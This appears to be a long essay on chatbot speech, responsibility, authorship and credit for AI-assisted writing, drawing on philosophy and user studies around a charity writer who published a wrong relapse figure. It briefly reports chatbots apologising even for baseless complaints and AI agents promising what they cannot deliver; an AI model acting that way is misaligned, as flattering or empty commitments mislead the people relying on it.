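Marks and Tegmark found patterns of activity inside two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they altered this activity, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. This suggests that the models have something a little like beliefs.

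Newer evidence also points to a partial ability. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested 12 models on Moore's paradox, the oddity of sentences such as "It's raining, but I don't believe it's raining". The models mostly recognised the oddity, and they followed a norm of assertion when speaking. But when listening, they did not use that norm to work out what was wrong, and their written reasoning suggested that they were recalling a rule.

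The idea of a proto-asserter may well describe what chatbots can do, but it explains little about responsibility. Adults treat a toddler's report about the zoo as weak evidence and check it with her father. If the report is false, they don't hold her half responsible for it.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless and that its users are playing a game of make-believe in which a character talks to them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend the first claim on the grounds that the outputs could have literal meaning only with certain intentions behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions.

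Mallory appeals to make-believe to avoid the conclusion that chatbot users are suffering from a mass delusion. Joseph Weizenbaum built an early chatbot called ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought this showed how easily a simple program could delude people. Mallory thinks she was more like someone who cries at a character's death in a play and would prefer not to have a colleague watching.

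People can learn facts through make-believe. Someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot is pretending that Italy is a boot to explain where the town is. A person can also pretend that a calculator has answered her question, and learn a sum by doing so. Williams and Bayne object that explaining chatbots this way treats them like calculators, when they seem much closer to human speakers in substance as well as appearance.

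The make-believe view still helps explain the charity writer's mistake. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), discussing a similar account by Ruyant, points out that the same words can be correct in the game, false about the world, and effective as an artifact. Within the game, a character told the writer that the relapse rate was 12%. She then put the number on a medical web page, which was not part of the game.

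Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, proposes a new category for chatbot output. Most theories of testimony assume that a testifier has intentions, can be criticized as a responsible agent, and is someone others can trust. Freiman accepts that chatbots meet none of these conditions, but thinks that treating them as instruments ignores that they communicate in sentences.

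In this account, AI-testimony must state or imply a proposition. An AI must have generated it with no person directly involved, and receiving it must feel much like hearing it from a human. A recorded station announcement and a text message that a phone reads aloud don't qualify, because a person composed the words. Freiman traces responsibility for AI-testimony to the people and institutions behind the system, but leaves open how to divide it among what may be a great many of them.

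The definition also makes knowledge too easy to get. Apart from the conditions above, it requires only that the proposition be true. If the chatbot had produced the 21% figure by luck, the writer would have met every condition and so, by this definition, known the relapse rate.

### Speaking for a company

If a chatbot can't answer for its sentences, it may be speaking on behalf of someone who can. Philip Nickel compares artificial speech to that of an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to the shop for flour. The request she makes there is her father's. Green and Michel describe a police department whose AI issues traffic fines. The fines are the department's because it has implicitly endorsed whatever the system produces.

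Williams and Bayne doubt that this covers general-purpose chatbots, because it is unclear whose statement the chatbot would be passing on. Probably nobody at the company that built the charity writer's chatbot had ever thought about relapse rates for this illness.

They also describe a dilemma that Butlin and Viebahn raise. Some proxies only read from a script, and the assertion belongs to the person they read it for. Others, such as spokespeople, can choose their own words and make their own assertions about what their employer believes. A chatbot does more than read from a script. But it can be a spokesperson only if it can make assertions, and calling it a proxy was meant to avoid having to show that it can.

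Löhr's objection concerns the listener. A drunk driver who causes an accident must answer to the whole community, but most speech creates narrower obligations. If a woman tells her neighbour that the bank is open on Sundays and it isn't, she owes an apology or an excuse only to him.

Löhr illustrates the problem with Alexa 2.0, an imaginary household assistant that keeps learning after its owner buys it. If the owner orders chocolate and gets socks, she should complain to Amazon, because Alexa is only a go-between. But suppose Alexa wrongly tells her the sun is shining, or agrees to turn on the oven at six and doesn't. Amazon had warned her that Alexa would make mistakes while it learned, and Amazon's technicians find no fault. Amazon would be responsible for a defective product, but Löhr thinks it isn't responsible for the false statement or the broken promise. The owner seems entitled to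 an explanation, but there is nobody who could owe her one.

Löhr argues that calling this an accident doesn't help. People can describe a slow elevator without implying that anyone is responsible, but calling something a statement or a promise implies that someone has made a commitment. So either chatbots don't really speak, in which case people have no language for what chatbots do, or people need to broaden the notion of responsibility to include chatbots, which is the option Löhr prefers.

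Denying that chatbots speak creates less difficulty than he suggests. Mallory and Freiman both describe chatbot output without crediting the chatbot with commitments, and people say that a clock says ten past three without thinking that the clock has an obligation to them. The other option is hard to judge until someone spells out what obligations a chatbot would have. A chatbot can correct a mistake and produce reasons, which is part of answerability, but it has no money to pay compensation and no reputation that it cares about.

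Amazon's excuse is also weaker than it looks, because it comes from a manual that Löhr made up. A company that sells a system to millions of people can measure how often the system is wrong and decide whether it is good enough to sell. So even if the company never told anyone that the sun was shining, it is responsible for much, however the law treats its warnings.

A more modest approach is to keep people responsible for what a chatbot says but make its claims easier to challenge. *Upholding Epistemic Agency* (2026) proposes that AI systems assert something only when they can attach a warrant that people can check and dispute. For a relapse rate, the warrant could simply be a link to the right table in a patient registry.

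### Chatbots that apologise

A person who stands behind a claim apologises when it turns out to be wrong and has done harm. Chatbots often produce apologies. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes an exchange in which a user opened a conversation with Microsoft Copilot by complaining that an earlier wrong answer had cost $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, understood how frustrating this could be, and wanted to help make things right.

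Magnus and colleagues compare chatbot apologies with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, the weightiest kind. Smith lists twelve features. For example, the person apologising accepts blame and is the right person to accept it, doesn't apologise for a smaller wrong to avoid addressing a serious one, feels sorrow or guilt, and commits to not repeating the wrong. A bank's recorded apology for keeping a caller on hold is at the other extreme. Magnus and colleagues think chatbot apologies belong with the recording, however well the wording fits the occasion.

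Smith's list describes an ideal apology, and a real one can lack some of its features, so Magnus and colleagues need further arguments. One is that apologising requires beliefs about oneself. A model produces the word "I" because its training text is full of it, and repeating other people's first-person sentences doesn't give it beliefs about itself. Another is that an apology can repair a relationship only if the person apologising recognises the wrong and can decide to change. Chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, even if the complaint is baseless, and some keep nothing from a conversation after the user closes it.

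Memory is the easiest of these problems to fix. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines AI agents that promise what they cannot deliver, and treats an agent's abilities as fixed by its setup. Some promises are then easy to test. If an agent promises to remember something, one can check whether it saved anything. An agent that saved a note about its mistake and then stopped repeating the mistake would have the outward part of one of Smith's twelve features. Magnus and colleagues would say that this shows no change of heart. They are probably right, but a user who has lost $130 may care more about whether the next answer is correct.

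Apologies also show a limit to make-believe. Magnus and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that make-believe works for assertions. Someone who pretends that a chatbot has told her the capital of Burkina Faso learns something about Burkina Faso, but if she pretends that it has apologised, she only adds to the story about the chatbot. They allow that this could change if chatbots apologised more profusely for worse mistakes and refused to apologise when they had been right. Users could then judge from the apology how serious the error was, much as they would from a warning light.

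If Magnus and colleagues are right, Löhr's preferred solution of broadening responsibility to include Alexa would give it a duty to apologise that it could never properly fulfil. In his examples, Alexa apologises for giving the wrong time for a film and promises to be more careful, which is what someone who has made a false statement owes the hearer. Williams and Bayne might call this a proto-apology, since parents make toddlers say sorry long before the children mean it. But parents do this because they expect the child to mean it one day.

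### Who owes the explanation

Suppose the charity writer discovers the error and wants to know who owes her an explanation for the 12% figure. The accounts differ on what the chatbot did, and several don't settle who that is.

| Account | What the chatbot did | Who owes the writer an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow and Flenady | Gave a reading, like an instrument | Anyone who had vouched for the chatbot |
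| Butlin and Viebahn | Produced a sentence without asserting it | Not the chatbot, which nobody can sanction |
| Almotahari | Gave an indication, but not its word | Not the chatbot, which was never cooperating with her |
| Williams and Bayne | Made a proto-assertion | Left open |
| Mallory | Supplied a prop for make-believe | Left open |
| Freiman | Produced a sentence that felt like testimony but was false | The people and institutions behind the system |
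| Löhr | Made a statement to her in particular | The chatbot, if the notion of responsibility can stretch that far |

The accounts largely agree about the charity's reader. By publishing the figure, the writer asserted it, and none of the accounts excuses her. She was also acting as a spokesperson for the charity, so the charity has to answer for it too. Löhr's point about narrow obligations applies here, since anyone can criticise the charity for carelessness, but the reader who believed the page and skipped an appointment has a complaint that others don't.

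Sparrow and Flenady's worry about unfairness doesn't help the writer much, because she could have looked up the figure in a registry. It would help her more if the charity had given her 200 figures to publish by five o'clock. In that case, whoever set the deadline should do most of the explaining.

The disagreement matters more if the reader asks the chatbot herself instead of visiting the page, because then no writer vouches for the figure. Sparrow and Flenady would say that she had no testimony at all if nobody had vouched for the chatbot's medical answers. Freiman would look to the developer and the many others behind the system. Löhr would say that the chatbot had made a commitment to her that no person or company can answer for. She would still be answerable, in Hieronymi's sense, for her own belief, because she settled the question for herself. But if Butlin and Viebahn are right and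 no company had adopted the chatbot's words as its own, nobody told her that the rate was 12%, so she can't resent anyone for telling her.

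## Who is the author of AI-assisted text?

The charity writer published the chatbot's paragraph on a page she had put together. She might have said the paragraph wasn't her own work if asked, but still typed her name if the page had needed a byline. Experiments on writing with AI suggest that many people would do both.

### Signing a text that feels like someone else's

Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, asked people to imagine visiting New York and to publish postcards to a friend on a blog-style website. The first of their two experiments took place in July 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and used GPT-3. Each of the 30 participants produced four postcards. They wrote one themselves, edited up to 30 words of one the AI had written, chose one from three AI versions, and accepted one exactly as the AI had written it.

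Participants then marked who each text should belong to on a scale from "me" to "AI", and they mostly assigned the AI's postcards to the AI. But when they filled in the website's blank author field, only six or seven of the 30 people mentioned AI for each kind of AI postcard. Nearly everyone else gave only their own name. Draxler and colleagues call this gap between felt ownership and declared authorship the AI ghostwriter effect.

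People felt more in control of a postcard when they could edit it than when they could only choose or accept one, but being able to edit did not significantly raise their sense of ownership. Whichever method they used, people who felt more in control also felt more ownership. This is a correlation, so it may also be that people who already thought of the text as theirs remembered having more control over it.

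Seventeen of the 30 people asked said labelling AI text should not be compulsory. Some saw the AI as a tool for saying what the writer wants to say. One thought friends would be offended to learn that the sender couldn't be bothered to write.

The second experiment, in December 2022, compared the AI with a human ghostwriter. Each of 96 people received two finished postcards written by GPT-3, one presented as the work of an AI and the other as the work of a person called Sasha. This time participants picked the author or authors from a list, and 71 of them (74%) named the AI while 79 (82%) named Sasha. Draxler and colleagues report this difference as highly significant, but their test statistic of 31.92 is impossible because these counts allow a maximum of 8. It is therefore unclear whether people credit a human ghostwriter more often than an AI.

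Participants also felt slightly more ownership of a postcard when they thought an AI had written it than when they thought a person had. The texts came from the same set, so the difference must be due to what participants believed about the writer. They may have felt that using a tool leaves more of the work to the user than hiring a person does.

The biggest difference is between the two experiments. At most 23% of people mentioned AI when they had a blank field, compared with 74% when they had a list that included "AI". The designs differed in other ways too, but people seem much more willing to credit an AI when they see a reminder that they can.

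### How much of it was yours?

More recent studies also find that people feel less ownership of text they write with AI. In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 people wrote an email alone, a proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI coach called Emma. The AI offered at most one sentence at a time, and only when the writer asked. Participants still felt less ownership of the AI-assisted texts than of the email, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale for the proposal and 0.85 points for the cover letter. Some of this difference may be due to the kind of text, since people may feel closer to an email than to a proposal with or without AI help.

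The AI imitated a writing sample from half of the participants. They felt about 0.43 points more ownership of their text than the others did, although the AI's share of it was about five percentage points larger. A chatbot that sounds like its user can therefore make her feel more like the author of a text, and more responsible for its wording, even though she wrote less of it.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study in this area, but also one of the weakest. It recorded the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote short essays using GPT-4o, a search engine, or no tools. It reports that those who used GPT-4o felt the least ownership of their essays.

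Kosmyna and colleagues report that after the first session, nine of the 18 people using GPT-4o claimed full ownership of their essays and three claimed none. Of the 18 people using a search engine, six claimed full ownership and none disowned their essays entirely. Of the 18 who worked without tools, 16 claimed full ownership. With groups this small, a few answers make a large difference.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, estimate that a study of this design needs about 159 participants, and point out inconsistencies in the reporting. They also question what the answers about ownership mean. The interviewers had asked participants how much of the essay was theirs and how much was ChatGPT's. Someone who pasted in half of an essay and says that half of it is hers is giving an accurate report, which doesn't show that AI has weakened her sense of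 agency.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) analysed 55 students who solved three programming problems, 29 with GPT-4.5 and 26 with an ordinary web search. The students with AI said on average that 45% of the code they submitted was their own, compared with 81% for the others. On a questionnaire about how far the code felt like theirs, the AI group scored 2.9 out of 5 and the web search group scored 4.3.

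So the feeling of ownership weakens, but this may be appropriate when people have done less of the work. It would be more worrying if they also thought they didn't have to explain or correct the text, which none of these studies tested. The charity writer could say "That sentence isn't really mine" and still accept that it was her job to check it.

### Forgetting whose idea it was

People can answer for a text more easily if they remember what is in it and where it came from. In the first session of Kosmyna and colleagues' study, none of the 18 people who had used GPT-4o could correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. In each of the other groups, at least 15 of 18 could. Stanković and colleagues point out that quoting a sentence is a narrow test, because someone can forget the wording of an argument and still understand it.

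Bergh and Vassar used a broader test, with ten questions about programming concepts and the details of the solutions. Students who used AI wrote better code, earning 89% of the marks, while those who didn't earned 69%. But the AI users scored 41% on the questions immediately afterwards, and the others scored 53%. The gap was about the same two days later, when 12 of the 29 students who had used AI couldn't recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with one of the 26 who hadn't. The students without AI also spent longer on the problems, about 24 minutes compared with 16, which may explain part of the difference.

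People also lose track of which ideas were theirs. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people think of short solutions to problems such as ocean plastic waste, then write a sentence about each. A GPT-4.1 mini chatbot supplied half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, participants saw the sentences again and had to say whether they had come up with the underlying idea on their own or with AI.

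| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Estimated chance of being right about the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 38% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79% |

When participants had written a sentence about the chatbot's idea, they claimed the idea as their own 62% of the time, more often than the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. When the chatbot had written up a participant's idea, participants credited the idea to the chatbot 36% of the time. They seem to have used who wrote the sentence as a clue to who had the idea. Zindulka and colleagues also found that participants overestimated their accuracy by 12 percentage points for ideas and 6 for sentences.

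The participants had worked on 40 ideas in about 75 minutes, which is more confusing than most writing. Still, people ordinarily mix their own work with a chatbot's, and participants' memory was least accurate in that mixed case. If the charity writer had put the 12% into a sentence of her own and her director asked a month later where the figure came from, she might sincerely say she had looked it up.

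### Two things people mean by "author"

When a president gives a speech that an aide wrote, journalists put their questions to the president. People use "author" both for whoever writes the words and for whoever answers for them, because one person usually does both. With AI-assisted text, the person who answers for the words often didn't write them.

This explains much of the ghostwriter effect. People may have thought about who came up with the words when asked whom a postcard should belong to, and about who was sending it when they filled in the author field. Giving different answers isn't inconsistent, but it can still mislead readers, who may take a name on a postcard to mean that the sender wrote it.

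Even the origin of the words can be unclear. A chatbot's sentence may be close to something in its training data that a person wrote. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) points out that users may plagiarise such people without knowing it. Tracing a sentence to its sources is still a largely unsolved technical problem, and companies generally don't disclose what their models learned from. If the charity's paragraph closely followed a hospital leaflet, the leaflet's writer had a better claim to the wording than either the charity writer or the chatbot.

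In Luciano Floridi's account of "distant writing", the user has the second role. As Mirończuk summarises it, the human is a designer who sets the requirements, selects from what the model generates, and remains accountable for the finished literary work. This seems right for a novel. A novelist can decide that the heroine misses her train without writing every sentence, and a fictional event needs no evidence. Mirończuk objects that design and final approval are not enough for research, where the author must also be able to defend the claims. The charity writer's page had the wrong relapse rate even though she had designed and approved it.

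*Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations* (Srivastava, 2025) proposes recording the roles of people and models in a "hybrid authorship graph", a network whose nodes are people, language models and texts. A link from a model to a document means the model drafted it, and a link from a person means the person wrote, guided or edited it. If the document later becomes training data, another link runs from the document back to the model.

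Srivastava proposes that software attach a "proof of interaction" to each document to show that a person was substantially involved. For example, a text editor could issue a cryptographic certificate that someone had edited a draft, without revealing the edits. The aim is for every published text to have an identifiable human who is accountable for it. Srivastava admits that people could fake the edits and that the system would add work and might threaten privacy.

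A larger problem is that a certificate of editing is weak evidence that anyone checked the text. If the charity writer had changed three words and signed the paragraph, the graph would have correctly linked it to her. The link would have helped a reader who wanted to complain, but it would not have made the figure more reliable.

Srivastava also suggests measuring a reader's uncertainty about who wrote a text, which he calls authorship entropy. If P(a) is the probability that candidate a wrote the text, the entropy is −Σ P(a) log P(a), summed over all candidates. With logarithms to base 2, a text equally likely to be by a person or by one particular model has an entropy of 1 bit. If the reader is 99% sure that the person wrote it, or 99% sure that the model did, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. The measure is about who originated the words, so it can be close to zero even when nobody takes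 responsibility for them.

### Is the accountable author a recent invention?

Srivastava believes that readers have been able to assume a human mind behind every text since cuneiform tablets. The philosopher David Gunkel thinks that the idea of an author who owns a text and answers for it is much more recent, and that people may outgrow it.

Gunkel draws on two French writers of the 1960s. Roland Barthes argued that a text's meaning comes from its readers and from the language it draws on, and that critics should stop looking for it in the author's intentions. Michel Foucault treated the author as a role that societies give to some texts and not to others. He argued that texts came to have authors in the modern sense when the authorities wanted someone to punish for them. Before that, stories and epics had long circulated without anyone asking who wrote them. If the role emerged over time,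 it may also disappear, and text from language models could hasten its disappearance.

Barthes's argument is persuasive about literature, because readers can enjoy an anonymous poem and argue about its meaning without consulting the poet. It is much less persuasive about claims of fact. The Code of Hammurabi, which is nearly 4,000 years old, punishes false accusations, so the idea that speakers must answer for what they say is far older than the modern idea of the author. Barthes's argument also doesn't help the charity's reader, who understood what "12%" meant but needed someone to have counted the relapses.

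People could therefore stop thinking of an author as the originator and owner of a text and still expect someone to answer for its claims. Scientific journals already lean this way.

### Why journals exclude AI

Many medical journals use authorship criteria from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. As Draxler and colleagues summarise them, an author must contribute significantly to conceiving the work or analysing its data, draft or critically revise it, approve the final version, and take responsibility for all aspects of it. A language model can now do much of what the first two criteria describe, but journals exclude AI because of the last one. A few early papers listed a chatbot as an author, but major publishers soon ruled this out and left responsibility with the humans.

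The philosopher Neil Levy objected in 2025 that human authors often fail this test too. Levy uses Shoemaker's distinction between attributability, answerability and accountability, and argues that in highly collaborative science there is often nobody who can answer for a whole paper. The physics paper with 99 authors that Hardwig described is an example. If journals accept those 99 people as authors, they can't exclude an AI just because it can't answer for the whole paper. Levy considers requiring each author to take responsibility only for their own contribution.

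Mirończuk develops this option into the idea of authorial warrant, a contributor's capacity to understand, justify and defend each claim in their contribution. A practical test is whether the contributor can reconstruct the reasoning behind a claim without treating "the model said so" as sufficient grounds. Each contributor needs warrant for their own part of a paper, as a statistician does for the statistics.

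This handles the part of Levy's objection about humans well, but the part about AI is harder. Mirończuk says that a language model can't hold warrant for claims because it can't understand, justify or defend them. On this view, it can't take responsibility for claims either, partly because it lacks warrant and partly because it isn't the kind of agent that can bear responsibility. The point about warrant is getting weaker, because current models often defend a claim better than the person using them, and whether they understand it is disputed. So the case for excluding AI from authorship depends mostly on what kind of agent a model is. That doesn't change with the size of its contribution, so a model that can't take responsibility for a whole paper can't take responsibility for one paragraph either.

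A team can also leave a claim unchecked when it combines several people's work. Suppose the chemist can defend the claim that a compound breaks down in sunlight, and the statistician can defend the claim that it appears in 30% of water samples. The paper concludes that the compound is harmless in rivers. If a language model drafted that conclusion and each assumed the other had checked it, nobody has warrant for the claim that most readers will remember. Requiring warrant for every claim would reveal the gap, but the team would still have to decide whose job it was to check the conclusion.

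### Handing over a task or a judgment

Mirończuk distinguishes between handing AI a routine task and handing it part of the judgment. In routine delegation, such as formatting a bibliography, the model's output doesn't ordinarily affect the substance of what the author decides. In cognitive delegation, the researcher uses the output as a basis for deciding which claims, sources, methods or interpretations should count. This distinction matters to Mirończuk, who doesn't want researchers to avoid AI or to be able to do everything without it.

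A researcher who asks a model for papers on a topic is delegating a routine task if she assesses each paper herself and doesn't assume the list is complete. If she treats the same list as the state of the field, she has delegated the decision about what counts as evidence. Mirończuk allows this kind of delegation too, but the researcher then has to evaluate the result in a way that suits the task.

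| What the researcher hands over | What can go wrong | What she should be able to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Language editing | The meaning changes | Why she accepts the new wording |
| Finding literature | Sources are missing or don't exist | Why these sources matter |
| Programming and analysis | The code or its assumptions are faulty | How the procedure works |
| Interpretation | She adopts a frame that isn't hers | Why the data support this reading |
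| Choice of method | The method quietly alters the results | Why it suits the question |
| Framing the question | The model takes over the project's aim | Why this is still her question |

Even language editing can alter what a text claims. If a model changes "the treatment may reduce relapses" to "the treatment reduces relapses", the sentence is smoother but makes a stronger claim, which the author will have to defend.

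The charity writer's delegation was cognitive, because she used the chatbot's output to decide what the relapse rate was. If she had found the 21% figure in a patient registry and asked the chatbot only to make her paragraph easier to read, the delegation would have been routine, as long as she checked that the edit preserved the number and its meaning. Readers might not notice any difference in style between the two pages.

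### How rarely people disclose AI use

Most journals that have rules about AI ask authors to say how they used it. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 leading journals in January 2025 and found that about 70% had an AI policy. Of these, 3,556 allowed authors to use AI but required disclosure, and 27 banned it. By October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

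He and Bu then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 of them, or about 0.1%, disclosed using AI for writing. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023, when few journals had a policy, to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. They also estimated AI use from statistical patterns in the wording and found that it grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one.

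By one estimate, only one in 40 papers with signs of AI use in early 2025 disclosed it. This figure is rough because it comes from dividing an estimated proportion of AI content by the share of papers with a disclosure, which are not quite the same kind of quantity. The search covered the methods and acknowledgements sections, so it would have missed disclosures made only in a cover letter. But even if the true figure were one in 10, most of the use would be undisclosed.

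Not all of these authors were hiding something. He and Bu can't distinguish polished grammar from generated arguments, and many researchers see polishing as harmless. In a survey of 5,229 academics that Mirończuk cites, more than 90% considered AI editing and translation acceptable under at least some conditions. Resnik and Hosseini, whose proposal Mirończuk also describes, would require disclosure only for intentional and substantial use, such as when a model produces analysis that affects a study's conclusions, and not for suggested phrases.

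Other authors may not know the rules, or may fear that reviewers will think less of them for using AI. Draxler and colleagues' experiments suggest that some also leave AI out because an acknowledgements section is a blank field, where few people mention it. This would be easier to fix, since many more authors would probably disclose their use of AI if the submission form listed common uses for them to tick. Their answers would not always be accurate, because they might have to remember which ideas came from a chatbot months earlier.

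### What a disclosure leaves out

Accurate disclosure of AI use does not show whether an author can justify the citations. Suppose two researchers each truthfully write, "I used a language model to suggest references." One read all 40 papers that the model suggested and rejected 15. The other pasted in the list. Only the first can say why each paper supports her argument. A third researcher, who never uses AI, might have copied 40 references from somebody else's article. He would have no AI use to disclose, but he couldn't justify his citations either.

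Mirończuk's main argument against relying on disclosure is that it records what someone did with a model, whereas warrant is a capacity of the person. More detailed disclosure forms don't solve the problem, because an author can describe every step accurately and still not understand the result. Disclosure is still useful for other purposes. For example, if a model wrote the code for an analysis, other researchers need to know that to repeat or check the work.

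AI-writing detectors are an even worse guide to warrant. They analyze the style of the finished text, and a researcher who understands her subject perfectly may have used AI to improve her English. Detectors also sometimes flag text that people wrote themselves in a second language. Mirończuk cites Hu's warning that this could act as a "style tax", with researchers flattening their prose so it doesn't look machine-made.

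Questions are a better test. Doctoral students have to explain their choices when they defend a thesis, as do authors when they reply to reviewers. Mirończuk suggests live questioning without a model as one way to find out what a contributor understands. The questions would cover evidence, assumptions and limitations, and the contributor wouldn't have to reproduce every result from scratch. Nobody has yet tested how well or how fairly this works. It would also be too slow for every paper, and a nervous author might do badly on work she understands.

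Journals could instead ask authors to confirm that they followed good practice, for instance that they read every source they cite. As Mirończuk concedes, people can lie about this just as easily as about using AI. But the form would at least remind an honest author to read the sources. The charity could likewise add one question to its publishing form: "Where did you check each medical figure?" The writer would have had to open the registry, leave the answer blank, or make something up.

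### Two proofs and their bylines

Two mathematical papers from late 2026 show how differently people can sign work that an AI originated. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding the lowest-weight set of links that connects all the points in a network. It uses no randomness and runs in time proportional to the size of the network. Computer scientists had been looking for such an algorithm for decades. Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that month. They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the work.

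On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that transforms the points of an infinite-dimensional space in a well-behaved way, and the problem was whether every operator must have some smaller part of the space that it never moves anything out of. The paper constructs an operator with no such part. According to the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

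If an author is whoever had the ideas, both papers are mainly the work of an AI, and Claude's byline is the more accurate one. Khanna and his colleagues avoid the ghostwriter effect in another way, by keeping their names on the paper and crediting the AI in the text for the ideas. This disclosure is far more informative than those most journals receive.

They are also authors in the sense that they answer for the work. They handed over about as much of the thinking as anyone could, but to simplify a proof they had to understand it well enough to see which parts were unnecessary. If another computer scientist finds a step unclear, she can ask any of the three and expect an explanation. This fits Mirończuk's account, in which researchers can have warrant for a result they couldn't have found themselves.

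Readers can also ask Claude about its proof, and may get excellent answers. But if the paper turned out to misstate the problem, Anthropic, not Claude, would have to withdraw it or explain the mistake to other mathematicians, because Anthropic posted it. The formal check makes such a mistake much less likely, so readers depend less on whoever is responsible for the proof than the charity's readers depended on the writer. Still, they can't tell from the byline which people confirmed the argument or how well those people understand it.

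Under the usual journal rules, an editor could accept the first paper as signed but would have to ask Anthropic for a human author for the second. One of the researchers who confirmed the proof could be that author. If she had worked through the argument, she would be in much the same position as Khanna and his colleagues. If she had only run the proof checker, she could, without relying on the model, justify the claim that the theorem is true, but she couldn't explain why it is true, which Mirończuk's definition also requires.

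## Who gets the credit and who gets the blame?

People who sign an AI-assisted text can expect blame if it is wrong, but may get little praise if it is right. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, argue that this may be fair. People deserve credit for a good outcome only if they put in effort, show talent or make a sacrifice, but they deserve blame for a bad one if they simply intend it or are careless. A language model lets people produce a good text with hardly any effort, which removes the usual grounds for credit but doesn't excuse publishing the text without reading it.

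Even without AI, people can be blamed for something they would get no credit for. Someone who brings a supermarket cake to a party gets no credit for the taste, but her friends will blame her if she forgets to mention that it contains nuts. AI puts people in this position much more often because it can do much more of their work.

The thesis compares people who use AI with people who don't. An older finding is that people tend to blame more strongly than they praise, even when no technology is involved. A survey in which AI users get more blame than credit therefore doesn't support the thesis unless it also measures how people judge those who worked without AI.

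The thesis's claim about blame is less secure than its claim about credit. Carelessness means taking less care than the situation calls for, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues themselves say that people who vet text should pay extra attention when a model generated it. If they are right, a quick skim that would be acceptable for a trusted colleague's draft may be negligent for a chatbot's, and using AI would increase the blame. As models improve, using AI could reduce the blame, since it may not be careless to accept an answer from a model that is almost never wrong on such questions.

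### Is checking an achievement?

Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect the asymmetry to create "achievement gaps", in which people and AI together produce something valuable that nobody can claim as an achievement. A translator whose job becomes supervising a translation model might get the blame for its mistakes but no credit for its good sentences.

The idea of achievement gaps comes from the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, who see them as a threat to meaningful work. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) distinguishes two versions of their claim. The weak version is that automation may open some achievement gaps, and the strong version is that it may leave people with fewer chances for achievement on balance. The strong version is much harder to establish because it depends on what people do instead. A translator whose work is automated, for example, may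 go on to translate novels that no publisher could previously afford to commission.

The argument also assumes that working with a model takes little skill. This is true of pasting in a paragraph, but checking a model's work can be difficult. People in Shaw and Nave's experiments usually accepted the wrong answers the chatbot gave them, so anyone who reliably catches plausible errors does something most people don't. Film directors and newspaper editors get credit for selecting and correcting what other people produce.

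Suppose the charity writer asks the chatbot for 200 medical figures, and ten of those it gives her are wrong. She traces every figure to a registry or a study and corrects all ten, including one that was wrong only because two studies defined relapse differently. She deserves credit for the accuracy of the figures, though not for the prose.

A person who corrects the errors in AI text may not get credit for it. Her pages look just like those of a colleague who checked nothing and was lucky, because readers can't see the errors she removed. Copy-editors have always had this problem. An employer could reduce the problem by keeping a record of corrections, but the public would still mostly notice the errors that remained.

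### Robin's blog post

*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment on how ordinary people assign credit and blame. The 1,802 participants, in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore, each read a story about Robin, who produces a blog post, skims it and publishes it online.

Depending on the version, Robin writes the post with a standard language model such as ChatGPT, with a personalised model further trained on Robin's own past writing, or by hand using information from the internet. The post contains either information that could help many people or disinformation that could harm them. Participants rated how much of the credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 (none) to 100 (all of it).

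The table shows how average ratings differed between versions. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Country | Credit: standard model compared with no AI | Credit: personalised model compared with standard | Blame: standard model compared with no AI | Blame: personalised model compared with standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | +14.3* | +11.4* | +1.8 |
| United States | −24.7* | +17.6* | +5.5 | −2.7 |
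| China | −11.8* | +5.1 | −3.1 | +5.3* |
| Singapore | No data | +17.6* | No data | +3.7 |

Singapore has no comparison with unaided writing because a programming error showed those participants information about language models before they gave their ratings.

The results for credit fit the thesis well. In all three countries with a comparison, Robin got less credit for using a standard model. Personalising the model restored most of the lost credit in Britain and America, and less than half of it in China. Some participants explained that the personalised model drew on Robin's own ideas and earlier work. So people seem willing to credit effort made long before the task, even if the task itself took only a few prompts.

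*Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* describes two studies in which 774 people in the UK judged identical paintings. Participants gave artists more credit for using a personalised model than a standard one, but they did not find the paintings more beautiful and were no more willing to call them true art.

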